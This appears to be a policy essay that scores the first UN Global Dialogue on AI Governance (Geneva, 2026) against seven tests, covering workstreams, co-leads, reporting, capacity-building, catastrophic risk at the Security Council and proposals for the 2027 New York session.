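1. AI holds great promise for development but has wide social, economic and other implications. Countries need to weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity, because access alone isn't enough.
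2. Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills still determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI. Investment, cooperation and shared knowledge are "essential".
3. Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
4. No government, company or institution can govern AI alone. The UN is a distinctive place to make existing initiatives more coherent.

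A well-informed diplomat could have predicted most of this before the meeting. The Co-Chairs were more informative about disagreement. The Center on International Cooperation quotes them as noting that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". Bąk and colleagues call institutional forms architecture, so governments did discuss their subject, and disagreed about it.

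Participants in Geneva called for a shift from abstract ethics to concrete implementation, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). Hardly anyone there seems to have defended declarations, which is a problem for the essay because it treats the preference for fine words as the main obstacle. Agreeing on what the UN should build is apparently much harder than agreeing that it should build something.

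Surprisingly, none of the four areas mentions the safety of AI systems. The most visible trace of the safety session is the word "interoperable" in the fourth. Two of the areas are largely about capacity, which governments had ranked first in the earlier consultations, while most other groups had put safety first. The Co-Chairs were listing points of agreement among governments, so it's unsurprising that the list resembles the governments' ranking, but it does suggest that the other groups' rankings had little influence.

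### The scores

The essay's first four tests were meant to be met by the close of the session. Scoring them on the evening of 7 July would be harsh because, according to the Global Network Initiative, Tammsaar described the Dialogue as a three-phase process ending with the summary and follow-up. The table therefore uses evidence published up to early December.

| Test | Score | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
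| 1. A short list of workstreams | Not met | Four broad areas of agreement, with no continuing work attached to them |
| 2. Named stewards | Not met | Eight named co-leads, but no listed duties after the session |
| 3. A reporting cycle | Partly met | A yearly meeting, a yearly science report and a report by UN agencies on capacity-building, but no reports by governments or companies |
| 4. A formal route for evidence | Partly met | A guaranteed place for the Scientific Panel, but no duty to answer anyone else's submission |
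| 5. Capacity-building as the foundation | Partly met | Prominent in the Co-Chairs' findings, but the Global Fund for AI is still a proposal |
| 6. Affected groups' knowledge visibly shapes conclusions | Not met | No published check of whose evidence changed the findings |
| 7. A standing mechanism on catastrophic risk | Not met | No workstream, and no mention in the four areas |

This is partly excusable, because the Co-Chairs had no budget and couldn't have commissioned independent tests of frontier models. But they could have proposed three topics for continuing work and named volunteers.

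The Co-Chairs may have had a good reason to hold back. Joris de Mooij of the Center on International Cooperation writes that they had to deliberate carefully to keep every member state on board, even when designing the clusters. A list of three priorities would have left out those of many governments. Avoiding a dispute over those omissions was defensible for a first session, but the next Co-Chairs will now face it.

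Two proposals came close to being workstreams. Costa Rica suggested that countries achieve "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027, according to Chatham House. They would agree on terminology, comparable risk classes, consistent documentation, compatible incident reports, and ways to evaluate models in several languages. A company in Accra that sells loan-scoring software in Ghana, Kenya and Brazil could then give all three regulators the same documents. If the software failed in Kenya, officials in Brazil would receive a report they could use.

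The other proposal came from the five civil society coalitions whose joint read-out the Global Network Initiative published. They asked for a working group on the authenticity of online content, with resources and specific deliverables before the New York session. Neither this proposal nor Costa Rica's appears in the four areas, although both had a subject and a date, and Costa Rica's also had a government behind it.

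### Were the co-leads stewards?

The eight co-leads were the closest thing Geneva had to stewards. Each had a subject and a public role. The four governments among them came from Africa, the Caribbean, Central America and Europe, so the group was fairly balanced, although it included no Asian government.

But the UN had asked for people to co-chair discussions "during the meeting", according to Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue*. Even in the meeting, UN staff did some of the work. The safety session opened with facilitators from the UN's computing centre and its disaster-risk office, according to the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*. The civil society coalitions later asked organisers to explain the co-leads' role more clearly "in order to set the correct expectations", which suggests that some participants had expected the role to involve more than it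 did.

Nobody could hold the co-leads to account afterwards either, because they had not promised to do anything after 7 July. The safety session's co-leads, Finlay and the Costa Rican minister Paula Bogantes Zamora, both kept working on the subject, but they did so voluntarily.

This would be one of the easiest tests to pass. The new Co-Chairs could write to the eight co-leads, ask each pair for a two-page progress report by April, and replace anyone who declined. Ministers change jobs, so the letters should go to their ministries too.

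### Did the submissions change anything?

Aneja and Gupta credited the organisers with asking contributors how the Dialogue should work and what it could add, instead of assuming it was useful, but found it unclear how, or how far, the UN would use the answers. The Global Network Initiative reports that participants in discussion groups the day after the session concluded that AI governance at the UN had yet to move from "symbolic inclusion to actual agency" for affected communities.

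Child protection is the best candidate for a traceable effect. In Geneva, states and UN agencies launched a Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection in the Age of AI. The children's rights charity 5Rights reports in *Leaders recommit to protecting children's rights at first UN AI Summit* that the launch followed a joint campaign it led. Children then featured in the third area of convergence, and the Center on International Cooperation identified their protection as a prominent theme in the Co-Chairs' account.

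The order of events fits 5Rights' claim of influence, but 5Rights has an interest in making that claim, and child safety might well have become a theme without the campaign. Guterres had said at the opening that any future agreement must put safety first, especially the safety of children, and few governments would object to that. Even if the campaign did make the difference, it worked by winning over governments and UN agencies rather than by answering a UN questionnaire. Groups without such allies most need a formal way to submit evidence.

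Two other requests did less well. The civil society coalitions wanted the Co-Chairs to "enshrine a 'precautionary approach'" as the baseline for developing and using AI. The Co-Chairs instead wrote that opportunities should be weighed against risks. This is a weaker rule, because a precautionary approach can hold a product back over serious doubt about its safety, while a government that weighs risks and benefits may accept that doubt if it expects large benefits.

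The coalitions also wanted governments to treat AI's energy use, mining and labour conditions as core subjects, but none of the four areas mentions the environment. Their read-out appeared on 31 July, after the session, when the Co-Chairs were supposed to be reporting what delegates had already said. The omissions are therefore weak evidence that anyone ignored the coalitions.

### Is a yearly meeting a reporting cycle?

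A yearly meeting gives people a deadline for reporting and an audience to report to. The Scientific Panel uses part of the meeting to present an annual assessment, but that assessment covers AI itself, so a government could promise in July to train 50 auditors, train none, and never be mentioned in it.

UN agencies have an assignment closer to what the essay calls for. An inter-agency group led by the ITU and UNESCO must map what the UN offers in AI capacity-building, look for gaps and report back to the Dialogue. Officials from the ITU, UNESCO and the UN Development Programme presented the results on the second day, according to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, an automatic transcript of the plenary. The mapping found 623 initiatives by 66 UN bodies. Only 87 of the initiatives (14%) involved more than one body. It also found 498 research products but only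 152 items in the category that covers training.

These numbers are useful because somebody can repeat the count. If the share of joint initiatives is still 14% next year, delegates can ask why. They could also ask why the UN has produced more than three times as many research products as training items when governments say they mainly lack skilled people.

However, governments created the duty to report in the outcome of a UN process separate from the Geneva dialogue, the 20-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society. The duty also covers only UN agencies, not governments or companies, so it only partly meets test 3.

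The same evidence explains the score for capacity-building. The topic had its own session and a strong statement from the Co-Chairs, and the UN now has a better directory of available help. *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), from the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, had asked for commitments with "financing & measurable progress". The agencies' mapping could become a way to measure progress, but nobody in Geneva supplied financing on the scale Guterres had requested in February.

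### Catastrophic risk at the Security Council

On 23 September, eleven weeks after Geneva, the UN Security Council held a high-level meeting on AI and international security. Bengio, who co-chairs the Scientific Panel, warned of catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them.

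The heads of two AI companies made overlapping requests. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for rapid systems for reporting and classifying incidents, and secure channels for sharing newly found vulnerabilities. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted states to be able to evaluate frontier models for themselves.

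A workstream of the Dialogue could have begun with the incident definition in July. It would easily have found supporters, since a scientist and a company executive asked for incident reporting within weeks.

Unlike the Dialogue, the Security Council can discuss military AI, but it has only 15 members, and five of them, including the United States and China, can veto its decisions. Most of the countries that Bąk and colleagues want to involve have no seat. If the Council becomes the main UN venue for severe risks, those countries will again hear about the rules after others have discussed them. The Council hasn't taken on that role yet, and Xinhua reported appeals from the speakers but no decision.

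### How others judged the session

The main assessments since July mostly treat Geneva as a useful start, but they disagree about what was missing.

The Center on International Cooperation's assessment is among the more positive. De Mooij credits the first cycle with setting up a universal process, testing its format and finding areas of broad agreement. He thinks the forum's legitimacy and its main difficulty both come from including everyone, which makes its conclusions tend towards the "lowest common denominator". De Mooij co-wrote a detailed plan for this forum, so he has more reason than most to want an ambitious second cycle, but his diagnosis fits the four areas well.

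Chatham House sees the most promise in the "Dialogue of Dialogues", which was a session title in the programme and is now a proposal. Under it, the UN would link existing initiatives through a partnerships hub, and smaller coalitions would work on shared problems such as detecting deepfakes or pooling computing power. Chatham House compares this to the UN's climate science panel, civil aviation agency and health agency. The comparison seems generous, because the aviation and health agencies have treaties, permanent staff and regular budgets. Chatham House also concedes that the approach can't bind the United States or China and could increase fragmentation if the UN handles it badly.

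The civil society coalitions were more concerned with who spoke and how. They called the session an important start but found that women and Indigenous Peoples had too little voice, that human rights came up unevenly, and that governments and other participants had few chances to talk directly with each other. Lawyers writing for EJIL: Talk! made a related point, that "dialogues are not concurrent monologues". They found little common ground on basic principles in the national statements. The format may have contributed to this, since a minister reading a prepared statement can't respond to the previous speaker.

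Aneja and Gupta make the harshest of these judgements. They argue that speakers and scientists acknowledged harms without saying which companies or governments were responsible, and that evidence of many of these harms existed long before the Dialogue. They also describe the United States as absent, although it sent working-level officials. They want mandatory disclosure by companies and enforceable red lines, neither of which this forum can impose.

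More practically, they suggest separating issues that need more discussion from harms that researchers have already documented thoroughly. Sexual deepfakes belong in the second group. Annalena Baerbock, then President of the General Assembly, told the opening ceremony that 99% of deepfake content is reportedly sexual and that 96% targets women and girls, according to Xinhua. Delegates don't need another session to establish that this is a problem, so they could discuss how quickly a website should remove such an image and who should check that it does. Loss of control over AI systems would go in the first group, where a request for better evidence is more useful than a rule.

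This would give the Dialogue a way to choose workstreams, which the essay doesn't offer. Governments would still argue about which harms are well documented, but they could take that question to the Scientific Panel.

### Three steps from the safety co-leads

In September, Bogantes Zamora and Finlay (2026) urged the UN in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* to take what they called "no regret" actions. More broadly, they want developers to publish their safety protocols, report incidents and release new AI systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds.

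**A formal channel from science to policy.** Bogantes Zamora and Finlay write that the Panel's scientists and the diplomats work separately, with no structured way to talk to each other. They want the Panel's evidence to enter the negotiations before next May. The rules already let the Panel give updates up to twice a year, so the new Co-Chairs could schedule one just before governments discuss incident reporting. The scientists could explain which kinds of incident existing databases miss, without recommending a policy. Such an update would improve the score on test 4, but only for evidence that reaches the Panel.

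The UN would build a **common safety baseline** from existing texts, including the OECD principles, the Hiroshima code, the Seoul commitments, UNESCO's recommendation and the technical standards engineers use. This could save a small ministry a lot of reading, but it could also become another list of principles. Telling developers to be "responsible" would add nothing, but requiring a published incident report within 30 days would let outsiders see who had complied. The step also carries some risk, because some governments may treat a minimum standard as all they need to do.

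They suggest a trust fund for participation, like the one that supports the UN's climate science panel. The fund needn't be large. At $5,000 per person for travel, bringing two people from each of the 92 states that the UN counts as vulnerable would cost $920,000. They also want a small group of countries to run joint regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision. Financial regulators already do this across borders.

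Of the three, the trust fund would probably make the most difference for the money, because delegates have to attend to use a better channel or baseline. Money won't remove every barrier to attendance, though. The next session is in New York, so many participants will need American visas, and the civil society coalitions have asked the UN to help speakers from developing countries get them.

Bogantes Zamora and Finlay wrote that Geneva had "handed us the roadmap". Two months later, the Center on International Cooperation still listed the roadmap among what the new Co-Chairs had to shape.

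### Before New York

The new Co-Chairs, Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Cha of the Republic of Korea, have about six and a half months between their appointment and the session on 3 and 4 May 2027. They have to negotiate agreement among governments, whereas their predecessors, López and Tammsaar, could simply record the disagreement over scope, priorities and institutional forms.

The setting will also change, because the UN has scheduled the session back-to-back with its New York forum on science, technology and innovation for the Sustainable Development Goals. Chatham House had recommended keeping the ITU's AI for Good summit as a partner event because it attracts industry. The New York forum may draw fewer companies and more diplomats, which could help the negotiation but make it harder to question the people who build the models.

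The civil society coalitions urged the new Co-Chairs to consult people at the Internet Governance Forum in Nairobi, which falls about halfway between the two Dialogues. By early December, nobody had published a list of workstreams or stewards for the second cycle.

The UN will also have a new Secretary-General in January. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) says the choice comes at a critical moment for AI governance. Chatham House points out that the new Secretary-General can't abolish the Dialogue, because the General Assembly created it, but could give it less priority. The Dialogue depends on staff whom the Secretary-General and the UN agencies can assign to other work.

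The Compact's review, at which the Assembly may decide the Dialogue's future, should follow in September 2027, according to the Center on International Cooperation.
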